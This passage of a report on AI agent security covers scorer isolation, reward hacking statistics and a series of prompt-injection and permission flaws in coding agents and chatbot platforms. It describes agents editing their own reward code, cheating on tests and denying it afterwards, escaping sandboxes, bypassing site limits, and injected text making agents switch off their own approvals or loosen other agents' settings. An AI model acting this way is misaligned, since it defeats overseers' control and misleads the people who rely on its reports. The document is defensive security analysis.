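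A second language model that grades the work is harder to protect because it must read the work, which may contain a prompt injection. The designer can give the grader no tools and accept only a mark within a fixed range. An injection could still produce an undeserved top mark, but it couldn't change the grading rules or the marks given to other work.

Some agents help develop training software, so they may need permission to edit the scorer's source code. In that case, the training system should use only a version that a person has approved, and the agent should not be allowed to approve a version or choose which one runs.

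Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that an agent had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Ordinary configuration mistakes also weaken isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of transcripts from the company's recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach forbidden external resources, but did find configuration mistakes that models had used. No systems outside the sandbox were compromised as a result. Anthropic also added an automated check that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts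 a person.

Isolation also prevents tampering that better incentives wouldn't. A prompt injection can direct an agent to change a scorer even when the agent gains nothing from it, and an agent can overwrite a scoring file by mistake. Developers can isolate a scorer today without changing how they train the model. Removing the incentive to tamper would be a valuable second defence, especially against agents good enough at finding security flaws to break through the isolation.

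### Cheating without altering the scorer

An agent can cheat on a task without altering the scorer, for example by writing a program that gives correct answers only for the tests it can see. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of cheating from their definition of tampering. The scorer still works as designed, so stricter permissions on it would not prevent the cheating, but tests the agent can't read would help expose it.

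Published cheating rates usually combine the two. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models.

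Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan's measure counts crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent had permission to delete other teams' files, and no check stopped it from deleting one in use. Letting it delete only its own team's files, or blocking deletion while anyone is using a file, would fix this without any change to the scorer.

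User reports also suggest that altering tests is a small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 217 as reward hacking (cheating to satisfy a check) and 45 as test tampering. These counts are only a rough guide, because nobody has verified the reports and users may miss well-hidden changes to tests.

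Direct tampering does happen, however. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration. It trained a language model on tasks the model could game, and in a small fraction of later runs the model edited the code that computed its own reward.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*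 (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on anyone's judgement. Developers could plant similar shortcuts in their own tests, provided the agent can't alter the detector.

Agents may also break limits outside the task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Claude had permission to act on live sites, and evidently no check outside the model stopped these submissions. Removing web access is a sound fix for evaluations that can use copies of websites. For work that needs the real web, a runtime could let the agent read pages but require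 approval before it submits a form.

Access to teammates' work can also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

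The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A cheat can therefore still spread after the scorer correctly rejects it if the rejected work stays in a record that other agents read. The runtime should hold new submissions where only the scorer and human reviewers can read them, and add them to the shared record only after they pass.

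## Reported cases in deployed products

Security researchers have found many faults in agents that companies sell or use, and attackers have exploited at least one. Vendors describe such faults in public advisories, often with a CVE number, an identifier from an international catalogue of software flaws. In some of the cases below, an agent could change its own limits or another agent's. In others, an agent or the platform it ran on acted for someone who had no right to the result.

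### GitHub Copilot's approval setting

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In agent mode, it can read a project, edit files, run commands and connect to outside services. The editor asks the user to confirm before Copilot uses some sensitive tools. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls these confirmations the primary defence against injected text and the model's own errors. Copilot can read files without asking, because approving every call would be tedious.

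Copilot also had permission to edit files, including the editor's settings, and one of those settings turned the confirmations off. The user could see each edit and keep or undo it, but only after Copilot had saved the file. The editor reloaded its settings after every change, so a new setting took effect before the user had decided whether to keep it. The runtime did not check before saving whether the file controlled Copilot itself.

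Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, reported that injected text could make Copilot switch off its own approvals. Markus Vervier of the firm Persistent Security reported a similar flaw. A GitHub researcher, whom The Stack identifies as Michael Stepankin, found the same weakness through a different setting. In his test, a program started on the computer before the user could review the edit. These were demonstrations. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact as total but listed no exploitation.

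Microsoft, which owns GitHub, disclosed the flaw on 12 August 2025 and fixed it in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, a related editor. In VS Code, the agent now needs the user's confirmation to read or write files outside the project folder. This would not have stopped the attack Rehberger reported, which changed a settings file inside the folder. GitHub was also testing a second fix that covers this attack by requiring confirmation whenever the agent edits a sensitive file, such as a configuration file.

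Three months later, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which let an attacker bypass a security feature. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a post in which a researcher claims to have used the new flaw to get around the August fix. The official description doesn't mention the earlier flaw, so that post is the only evidence for the connection. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) lists VS Code 1.106.2 as the first fixed version and again reports no exploitation.

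The August flaw is a clear case of a confused deputy. The attacker had no permission to change the user's settings, but Copilot did, and it used that permission on a file named in the injected text. The flaw would count even under Karp's narrow definition, because the attacker designated the resource. Capabilities would therefore have helped, provided Copilot held references only to the project's source files.

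Stepankin found two more flaws that let Copilot send a user's GitHub access token to an outside server without confirmation. One was in a tool for fetching web pages, which skipped confirmation for sites on a list of trusted addresses. The editor kept that list for a different feature, and the code that checked addresses against it was faulty. The other was in a tool meant for testing websites on the user's own computer, which also opened external sites. Both tools now ask before opening a new address. Like the licence that Tymshare gave its compiler, the trusted list was reasonable for its original purpose but became dangerous when a new program relied on it.

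The models in these tests included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, and Stepankin could mislead each of them. Current models are much harder to mislead, but it still isn't safe to leave the settings file writable, because an agent can change its own limits with no attacker present. The agent in the earlier case did this when it gave itself write access to a whole home directory.

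### Two agents on one machine

After the Copilot reports, some vendors stopped their agents from editing their own settings. In September 2025, Rehberger showed that when a developer runs two coding agents on the same computer, such as GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code, one agent can still edit the other's settings. Willison (2025) summarizes the finding in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*.

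Each coding agent can write files under the developer's account. Its runtime may block changes to its own settings, but it treats the other agent's settings as ordinary files. Injected text can therefore lead the first agent to loosen the second agent's limits, and the second can then do the same for the first. Rehberger described the problem as "not well mitigated across the board", and the main fix Willison draws from it is isolation, such as running each agent in a locked-down container.

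Vendors would struggle to solve this one product at a time. With n agents on a machine, there are n(n − 1) ways for one agent to write to another's settings, which means six for three agents and twenty for five. Each vendor would have to keep a list of where every other vendor stores its settings and update it whenever one of them moved a file. A rule in the operating system needs to cover each settings file only once. The developer could, for example, run the agents under a separate account that cannot write to any of these files.

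The first agent is a confused deputy here, as Copilot was, but the second may not be one. The second agent's runtime correctly applies a settings file that the developer's account is allowed to change, much as the office monitor correctly skipped every server on the maintenance list. A check of the second agent's own permissions would find nothing wrong.

### Later reports about settings files

Reports from 2026 describe the same fault in more products. They also show how a repair can miss part of it.

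Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox. The sandbox let those commands write to a folder that held the agent's settings. Claude Code made one settings file in the folder read-only, but protected another only if it already existed when the program started. According to OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox the next time it started. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 and credits an outside reporter. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, which most users received automatically.

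The designers had protected a file instead of a file name, a mistake much like the one Tripunitara and Li found in the method of marking objects. It is safer to prevent anything in the sandbox from creating, replacing or changing a file anywhere the agent takes its settings from.

Any hostile program that the agent ran in the sandbox, perhaps as part of a software package, could have exploited this flaw without injected text or a mistake by the model. The confused deputy was the trusted part of Claude Code, which started with the developer's full rights and used them to run commands that a restricted program had written.

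Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, had a related flaw in its support for a Claude Code feature that lets developers define commands to run automatically at certain points in a session. Cursor could load these commands from a Claude settings file in the project folder and run them without asking the user for approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, the file could come from a malicious project or from an agent, and the commands would run with the user's rights after the agent finished a turn. The possible results included escape from the sandbox and access to local data. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

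Rehberger demonstrated an agent writing to another product's settings, whereas Cursor read settings meant for another product. The contents of a Claude file could therefore run on the machines of developers who had never installed Claude Code and would have had little reason to watch for such a file. A vendor deciding which files to protect has to consider every file its product acts on, including those meant for other products. If the file came with a malicious project, the attack did not require misleading an agent, and the fault was that Cursor ran a stranger's commands without asking the user.

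### Four reports about Kiro

Four such reports concern Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The earliest concerned a version from the summer of 2025 that could change its own settings files, or the settings files for its connections to outside tools, without asking a person. An attacker who injected instructions could use this to run code of their choice. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the flaw existed in both of Kiro's modes, Autopilot and Supervised. The 1 August 2025 fix added a confirmation only in Supervised mode.

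In 2026, researchers at Kodem Security and Intezer reported that Kiro could still rewrite the file that lists its tool connections, then start a program named there, without approval for either step. Hidden text on a web page could trigger this. Smith describes the attack as a controlled demonstration in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*. The researchers confirmed the flaw in versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16 and found it fixed in 0.11.130. AWS did not assign it a CVE number.

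AWS assigned a CVE identifier to a closely related fault in Kiro, which it disclosed in June 2026. Kiro's file-writing tool placed too few restrictions on files whose contents run automatically, for instance when a developer opens a folder. *CVE-2026-10591* (AWS, 2026) acknowledges Cymulate's help and lists version 0.11 as the fix, with no workaround for older versions. Such a file can defeat the approval process even if it contains none of the agent's settings, because an agent that must ask before running a command could write the command into the file and leave the editor to run it later.

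The remaining report concerns Kiro's command-line version, which asks the user for approval before it runs a tool. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026), the program that displayed this request didn't check where the answer came from. On most systems, a user can feed one program's output into another as if someone had typed it, and text that reached Kiro this way could approve a tool call. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.28.0.

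The runtime exercised the user's rights correctly once it had an approval, but it had no record of where the approval came from. Checking the source matters in any design where a person is the overseer, because an approval is worth little unless the runtime can confirm that a person gave it. The next section returns to programs that answer approval prompts on a person's behalf.

AWS's 2025 bulletin also covers Amazon Q Developer, another of its coding assistants. It could run some common commands, such as those that search files or look up network addresses, without confirmation because they seemed harmless. Attackers could inject text that made the agent use these commands to run code or leak information. In some cases, invisible characters disguised the command, so even a user reading the screen carefully could have missed what it did. In July 2025, AWS released two updates that require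 confirmation for these commands.

Many of the fixes in this group ask the user to confirm the agent's action. That is better than letting the agent act alone, but Anthropic's study of testers found that people catch fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grows. For files that set the agent's limits, vendors would do better to remove the agent's write permission entirely. Developers seldom need an agent to change these files, and they can make any necessary edits themselves.

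### Meta's support assistant

The largest known case of harm involved an AI support assistant, not a coding agent or a settings file. Meta launched the assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March, offering help at any hour with nearly any problem (Meta, 2026). Its jobs included helping people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, calls this tool High Touch Support.

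The tool had permission to have a password reset link emailed, and the person asking for help supplied the address. A separate part of the system should have checked that this address matched the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not. So anyone could ask for help with a stranger's account and receive the link. If the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, the attacker could then reset the password and take over the account.

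Attackers used this for more than six weeks. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach from 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. Some news reports give this as a minimum, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which says "at least". In its letter, Meta treats its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset passwords through the tool may have been the accounts' real owners. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta describes the national figure in the same way. The true number is therefore probably somewhat lower than 20,225.

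The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. SecurityWeek adds that the attackers reportedly sold many of the accounts. They could have read each owner's private messages, contact details and date of birth, although Meta says it doesn't know what they actually viewed.

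On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched the tool off and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. It then made the affected users prove their identity and choose new passwords. Meta promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back, and began a review of account recovery across its other products.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes the case as an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem in a chat window. This seems right, because the attacker had no right to reset the account, but the tool did and reset it for the attacker. The case also matches the narrower definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because the attacker was the user the tool was serving, and no web page or document contained injected text.

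Meta describes a more ordinary fault. It says in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. Both descriptions can be true, because a confused deputy often arises when one program assumes that another has checked the request. A web form with the same bug would have sent the same links. The language model may have made the attack easier to discover and repeat, but nothing in Meta's letter suggests that the attack depended on a mistake by the model.

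The essay's explanation is that companies relied on support staff to notice when a request looked wrong, so they never wrote many of their authorization rules into software. When an agent replaces the staff, this protection disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. The warning is useful, but it may overstate how reliable staff are, since they also approve requests they shouldn't.

Stack Overflow proposes that the software should refuse to change an account unless the user has logged in as its owner. This would suit most requests, but not account recovery, which is for people who can't log in. Meta's planned check works for them because it compares the address they supply with the one on file. A simpler design would let the tool send a link only to the address already on the account. The requester would not supply an address, so developers would have no comparison to remember to include.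 People who had also lost access to their email would need another route, preferably one with stronger proof of identity.

Changing who controls an account is a form of policy administration, and Meta's tool could start that process based on a stranger's unverified claim. Limiting how often it could do so might have reduced the harm. According to the essay, the tool repeated the same sensitive action for unrelated accounts, a pattern that monitoring could have detected well before six weeks had passed.

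### Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer service, banking and health care. Developers write instructions for each chatbot and can add blocks of their own code. In July 2026, the security firm Varonis published details of a flaw in Dialogflow CX, which it named Rogue Agent. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) was the first report of it.

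The permission to edit one chatbot's instructions and code belonged to a person, not to the agent, so the likely attackers were a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. According to The Hacker News (2026), all the chatbots in a customer's project that used code blocks ran them in one shared environment that Google managed. Nothing separated the chatbots inside it, and a code block from one could alter the shared program that ran the code of all the others.

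Varonis showed that someone who could edit one chatbot could read the other chatbots' conversations and send messages as those chatbots, such as a request that a customer re-enter a password. The chatbots' shared environment also had unrestricted internet access, which bypassed the controls that Google Cloud customers use to keep data inside their own services. Code in that environment could obtain a credential for one of Google's internal accounts, although the account had few rights.

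Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first repair in April 2026 and finished the work in June, about seven months after the report. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise", and Varonis found no sign of attacks either. This is only weak evidence that no attacks took place, because Google's customer logs did not record the change to the shared program or the code the attacker added, and customers could not inspect the environment themselves. They could look for unexpected edits to their chatbots, which did leave a trace.

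The fault in Rogue Agent was that the runtime failed Anderson's first requirement, since the programs it controlled could tamper with it. An attacker would have replaced part of the runtime, which would then have followed the new code. Nobody had to mislead a model or a program about whose request it was serving, so it isn't useful to call this a confused-deputy case. The case also illustrates the difference between permission and authority, because a developer with permission to edit one chatbot had authority over every chatbot in the project that ran code. The Hacker News concludes that companies should treat the right to edit an agent as a right to run code, and should review who holds it. Giving each chatbot its own environment, with a runtime that its code can't write to, would limit the developer's authority to the chatbot they had permission to edit.

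Other flaws in the same product do involve a deputy. Dialogflow reaches other parts of Google Cloud through its own service identity, which has broad rights there. Tenable reported that some of the tools developers could attach to a chatbot ran under this identity, so a developer who was allowed to edit tools could reach Google services they had no right to use. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes much the same problem with webhooks, which are calls a chatbot makes to an outside service. In that case, a developer with rights over one chatbot could gain control of resources across the whole project.

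Both flaws closely resemble the one in Hardy's compiler. In each case, the service had both the developer's rights and its own, and it used its own for a destination the developer had chosen. Exploiting the flaws did not require prompt injection, and a chatbot with no language model could have had them too. Google fixed the webhook flaw on its servers in February 2025, ten months before the public record appeared.

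Another Dialogflow flaw, which is harder to classify, let users with certain roles take control of an entire project by importing a malicious set of chatbot instructions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* classes this as missing authorization, meaning that the import feature did not check whether the user was entitled to the result. Google fixed it on 15 March 2026. The classification matters less to a defender than the fact that, in each of these four cases, someone with a right over one chatbot could gain much broader rights.

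### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. Its starter toolkit creates everything an agent needs, including a store for its memories and a role. The role is the identity that AWS checks when the agent tries to use a resource.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that the toolkit creates by default. Each role gave its agent rights over resources throughout the customer's AWS account, not only the agent's own. The agent could read and change every other agent's memories, download the packaged code of any application in the account's registry, start other agents, and run code in any code interpreter.

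In its tests, Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's program. An attacker who took over a single agent could do the same to every agent in the account, which is why Unit 42 calls the fault "Agent God Mode". To read another agent's memories, the attacker needed only the memory store's identifier, which the downloaded program contained. These two permissions each looked like a moderate risk but were much more dangerous together.

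Unit 42 assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent. It did not report attacks on real customers, and its parent company sells products that look for this kind of fault. But AWS did not dispute the finding. It told the researchers that the default roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation, which now recommends that customers write a narrower role before they deploy an agent.

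A warning is a weak fix because it depends on every developer reading it and then doing extra work. It would be better to fix the problem in the toolkit. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and program package, so it should be able to write a role that covers only those resources. This would follow the object-capability rule of parenthood.

Much of this case involves excessive permissions and no confused deputy. An agent that reads another's memories uses a permission granted by its own role. The code interpreters are different because each runs under a separate role, so an agent with few permissions could run its code through an interpreter with many. Similarly, a minor agent could start a more powerful one and give it a task. In both situations, the more powerful program needs to identify who it is acting for, and the default role let every agent in the account use it.

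### How common the faults are

Of these cases, only the Instagram takeovers involved confirmed attacks on the public. Researchers found the other faults, usually reported them privately and published after the vendor had fixed them. Their demonstrations reveal little about how often attackers tried to exploit the faults, especially in products that kept no record of the relevant changes.

Case reports also can't show how many agents have such faults, because nobody knows how many products researchers examined without finding any. Four reports about Kiro might mean that it was unusually weak, or only that several firms happened to study it. Companies that reward outside researchers and publish advisories will appear in more reports than companies that do neither. The Instagram figure doesn't measure how common faults are either, because it counts the accounts exposed by a single fault.

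Searching the CVE catalogue for similar flaws would miss many of them. Neither Rogue Agent nor the Kiro flaw that Kodem Security and Intezer found has a CVE number. The flaws that do have one are filed under several categories. Microsoft classed the first Copilot flaw as command injection and the later one as improper access control, while the Dialogflow flaws are listed under improper privilege management and missing authorization. None of these categories is specific to flaws that let an agent change its own overseer. Estimating how common such flaws are requires choosing a set of products in advance and examining each one for them.

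## Audits and surveys of deployed agent systems

Several studies from 2026 examined agent systems that the researchers selected rather than sampled at random. Some researchers read source code, some tried products as an ordinary user would, and some compared published designs.

### Checking the tool but not the request

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies most of the runtime. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether each framework, by default, checks the actual values in a proposed call against a policy before running the call.

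None of them does. All three limit which tools the model can call, which the paper calls "capability gating". The term is unrelated to capabilities in the access-control sense. A permitted tool will accept any arguments of the right form.

LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers who want a step that asks a person have to add it themselves. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model but raises no security alarm. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and relies on an access key whose scope the developer can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Stripe's remote server may make further checks, which the audit did not cover.

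Mellafe Zuvic also gave LangChain a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. The call redirected a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out, and LlamaIndex did the same in a similar test. The agent had permission to update the account, and nothing checked whether the merchant had approved the new one.

These are weak defaults rather than flaws in a particular product, because a developer can add the missing check. The audit doesn't show how many do. The same gap would matter for an overseer if an agent had a tool for updating its own configuration. These frameworks would check that the tool exists and that the new value has the right form, but not whether the value loosens the agent's limits.

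### ScopeGate

The paper's repair is ScopeGate, a small program that checks each call between the model and the tools:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: restricted arguments, such as an account number, must be on a list of approved values.
3. Money: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, which limits accidental or malicious repeats.
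5. Default denial: ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The policy has to come from people, and no part of it may derive from a model's output, even a part prepared before the agent started. Otherwise, injected text that changed the call could also change the list of approved values. Surapani and colleagues find the same circularity in systems that use a model to turn the user's request into a policy for that same model.

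ScopeGate blocked all 48 forbidden calls in a fixed set of variants, which included altered spellings and malformed numbers. An earlier version had let one through because it didn't check that the amount was a number before comparing it with the ceiling. In another test, a language model made 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 attempts that were forbidden calls. Nine others were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that it allowed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

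These results cover one author's list of variants and one attacking model with a small budget. More fundamentally, ScopeGate can enforce only what the policy expresses. An injection could still make the agent refund the wrong customer if that customer is on the approved list and the amount is below the ceiling. A tool that runs arbitrary commands has no short list of safe values. ScopeGate also protects only calls that pass through it.

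The paper also compares how often 27 models attempt a forbidden call after reading injected text that presents the call as part of the user's task. The figures count attempts, not completed actions. The 12 cheaper models had a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper models, attempted the call every time. The flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some other flagship models had high rates.

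Mellafe Zuvic gives no paired confidence intervals for the two means, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The tests came from a single author, and some of the models are now old. Still, a company that tests its agent with a flagship model and then switches to a cheaper one should repeat the tests. The wording of the injection also mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden call in 28% of cases when the injected request was crude, and in every case when it seemed to belong to the task. Tests that use only crude injections can make a model look much safer than it is.

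### Answering prompts and changing the rules

Someone who leaves a coding agent running for hours may not want to answer its approval prompts at the computer. A phone app, a team's approval service or a plugin can answer them instead. *When Answering Is Administering* studied, mainly in Claude Code, what such an answer can do besides approve or deny the request.

In Claude Code, an answer to a permission prompt can include a change to the agent's rules as well as a yes or no, which makes "always allow" possible. According to the documentation, an answer can't override the user's prohibitions, and each decision did follow the rules in force at the time. But the attached change could remove a prohibition, and the removal lasted into later sessions. A party that the user trusted only to answer prompts could therefore rewrite the user's rules.

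The runtime was a confused deputy. It could write to the user's settings file on behalf of an answering party that could not, and no check stopped an answer from removing a restriction. In the researchers' tests, the user's restriction failed in every run where the answer included such a change and in no run where the answer was a plain approval. Claude Code's sandbox takes its limits from the same rules, so the change loosened the sandbox too. Restrictions an administrator had set centrally stayed in force. The newest release when the paper appeared still had the fault.

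To find out how often answers come from elsewhere, the researchers read the code of 70 relays, tools that forward an agent's prompts to a phone, a web page or a chat. The sample included Anthropic's Remote Control and every open-source relay they found above a popularity threshold.

| What the remote side can send | Relays |
|---|---|
| Only a decision | 37 |
| A choice among rule changes that the runtime or relay proposes | 25 |
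| Rule changes that it writes itself | 5 |
| Unclear from the code | 3 |

Remote Control was one of the five relays, about 7% of the sample, that forwarded any rule change. Its answers come from whoever controls the user's Claude account, so anyone who stole the account could also change the rules on the user's computer.

These products had in effect combined the power to decide a request with the power to change the rules, whereas administrative role-based access control keeps such powers separate. A runtime could separate them by refusing all rule changes, but users would lose the "always allow" option. The researchers therefore worked out exactly which rule changes a runtime can accept safely.

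### What a runtime must record

Let R be the current rules, and let M(R) be the set of actions that at least one check refuses under them. A proposed change u produces the new rules u(R). If the runtime keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it can safely accept the change only if

M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R).

The system must still refuse everything it refused before. Without a record of who wrote each rule, any rule could be the user's. A runtime that let a plugin remove a prohibition the plugin had added would also let it remove an identical one the user had written.

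The condition has to hold for every check that reads the rules. A new "allow" rule is harmless in a permission check where prohibitions always take precedence. But a sandbox may use the "allow" rules as its list of reachable websites or folders, so the same rule can widen the sandbox. A filter that protected only the prohibitions failed to preserve a sandbox restriction in more than a third of 20,000 simulated runs.

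A runtime that records authorship can accept more. Let R_c be the rules that party c wrote, and u(R)_c that party's rules after the change. The runtime can accept a change from party e if

M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

Each party can then lift its own restrictions but nobody else's. The easiest way to enforce this is to label every rule with its author and let a party change only the rules that carry its label. Each party needs its own label, because if all plugins shared one, any plugin could remove the restrictions a security plugin had added. The labels must also be stored where the answering parties can't edit them.

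Checking at each step whether someone's rule still forbids the action isn't enough. If another party duplicated the user's prohibition, the runtime would treat the original as unnecessary, even though that party could later withdraw the duplicate.

Labels also help when a user uninstalls a plugin. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, labels the rules that an extension adds and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Claude Code stores each rule as plain text without recording who added it, so neither Claude Code nor an investigator who later reads the settings can tell a plugin's rule from an identical one that the user wrote.

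Labels can't protect a check that relies only on an allowlist, because anything one party adds to the list becomes permitted for everyone. The runtime has to refuse such additions or read the list from a source that answers can't change.

Answering "Always allow" can cause trouble even if the answer itself contains no rule change, because some runtimes then save a broad rule, such as one that permits every command beginning with the same word. The paper proves that saving answers is safe for every set of user prohibitions only if the saved rule never outranks a prohibition or covers only the exact call the user saw. The coding agent opencode met neither condition. It applied the most recent matching rule, so a broad saved approval could override an earlier prohibition. Its development version has since adopted a safe method.

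The researchers used these results to predict whether the user's restrictions would survive in 13 permission designs from ten systems. They recorded five of the predictions before running the software, and all 13 were correct. Five designs kept the restrictions and seven lost them. The last one, in Codex, kept them in its permission check but lost some in its sandbox. These numbers don't measure how common the fault is, because the researchers selected designs in which an outside party could change something. Five other coding agents they examined let only the user answer prompts.

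Checking one change at a time also avoids the undecidable question that Harrison and colleagues studied. Without labels, an exact check may still be slow, because deciding whether the remaining prohibitions cover a deleted one is computationally hard when the rules mix several kinds of wildcard. Labels remove the need to compare rules.

The proposed repair is a single check where the runtime applies and saves rule changes from any answer. If the check rejects a change, it rejects the whole answer, because the answering party never agreed to the approval without the change. Modified copies of Claude Code with this check kept the user's rules and the sandbox intact in all 42 test runs. The repair should also break very little, since only two of the 2,227 plugins in Anthropic's community marketplace send rule changes, and both would keep working. Until vendors add such a check, administrators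 can protect important restrictions by setting them centrally.

### How agents ask for permission

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research designs with five commercial agents. All the research designs let permissions vary from user to user, but they differ in how much input they require. Six accept rules in ordinary language. Five require no rules from the user and have a model predict a policy from the task. Others offer fixed choices such as "always" and "never", or require labels, structured rules or program code.

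Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in each design: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. More than half of the designs had the first quality, and similar numbers had each of the others, but none had all three. No project had proved its enforcement code correct. The seL4 proofs suggest that such a proof is feasible for small programs, and the code that enforces permissions is usually a small part of an agent. Only six designs clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

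A design's threat model describes who might attack it and what they might try to do. Six of the 21 surveyed designs had none. Ten assumed an agent that means well but can make mistakes or follow injected text. Six treated tools from other companies as possible attackers, and only one treated the agent's provider as one. Twelve aimed to protect the agent's actions in general, while three aimed only to stop private data from leaking. The survey's categories have no separate entry for attacks on the permission system itself, so a design could pass every test based on its stated threat model and still let the agent change its policy file.

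The researchers created new accounts for the commercial agents in May and June 2026, gave each agent a few permissions where they could, and tried the available settings. They then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agents had lost access. The products tended to ask the user about nearly everything or to rely on an automatic reviewer that the user could barely control.

The Claude chatbot had permission to create email drafts, but it sometimes created one without the confirmation that its "Needs approval" setting promised. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An approval setting should either always prompt the user or state plainly that a model may answer instead.

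Researchers found no way to revoke folder access inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, once a user had let it read or delete files there. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Storing permissions in one place that every session must check would fix this.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode worked through a remote browser for which the researchers could set no permissions, and there it used Gmail without asking. The check in chat mode therefore did not protect the same account in agent mode. Codex was more transparent. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could switch it on or off only for the whole session, not for individual tools.

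These observations cover five products from two companies at one point in 2026. The researchers couldn't see the internal code, and vendors change such products often.

### Where the check belongs

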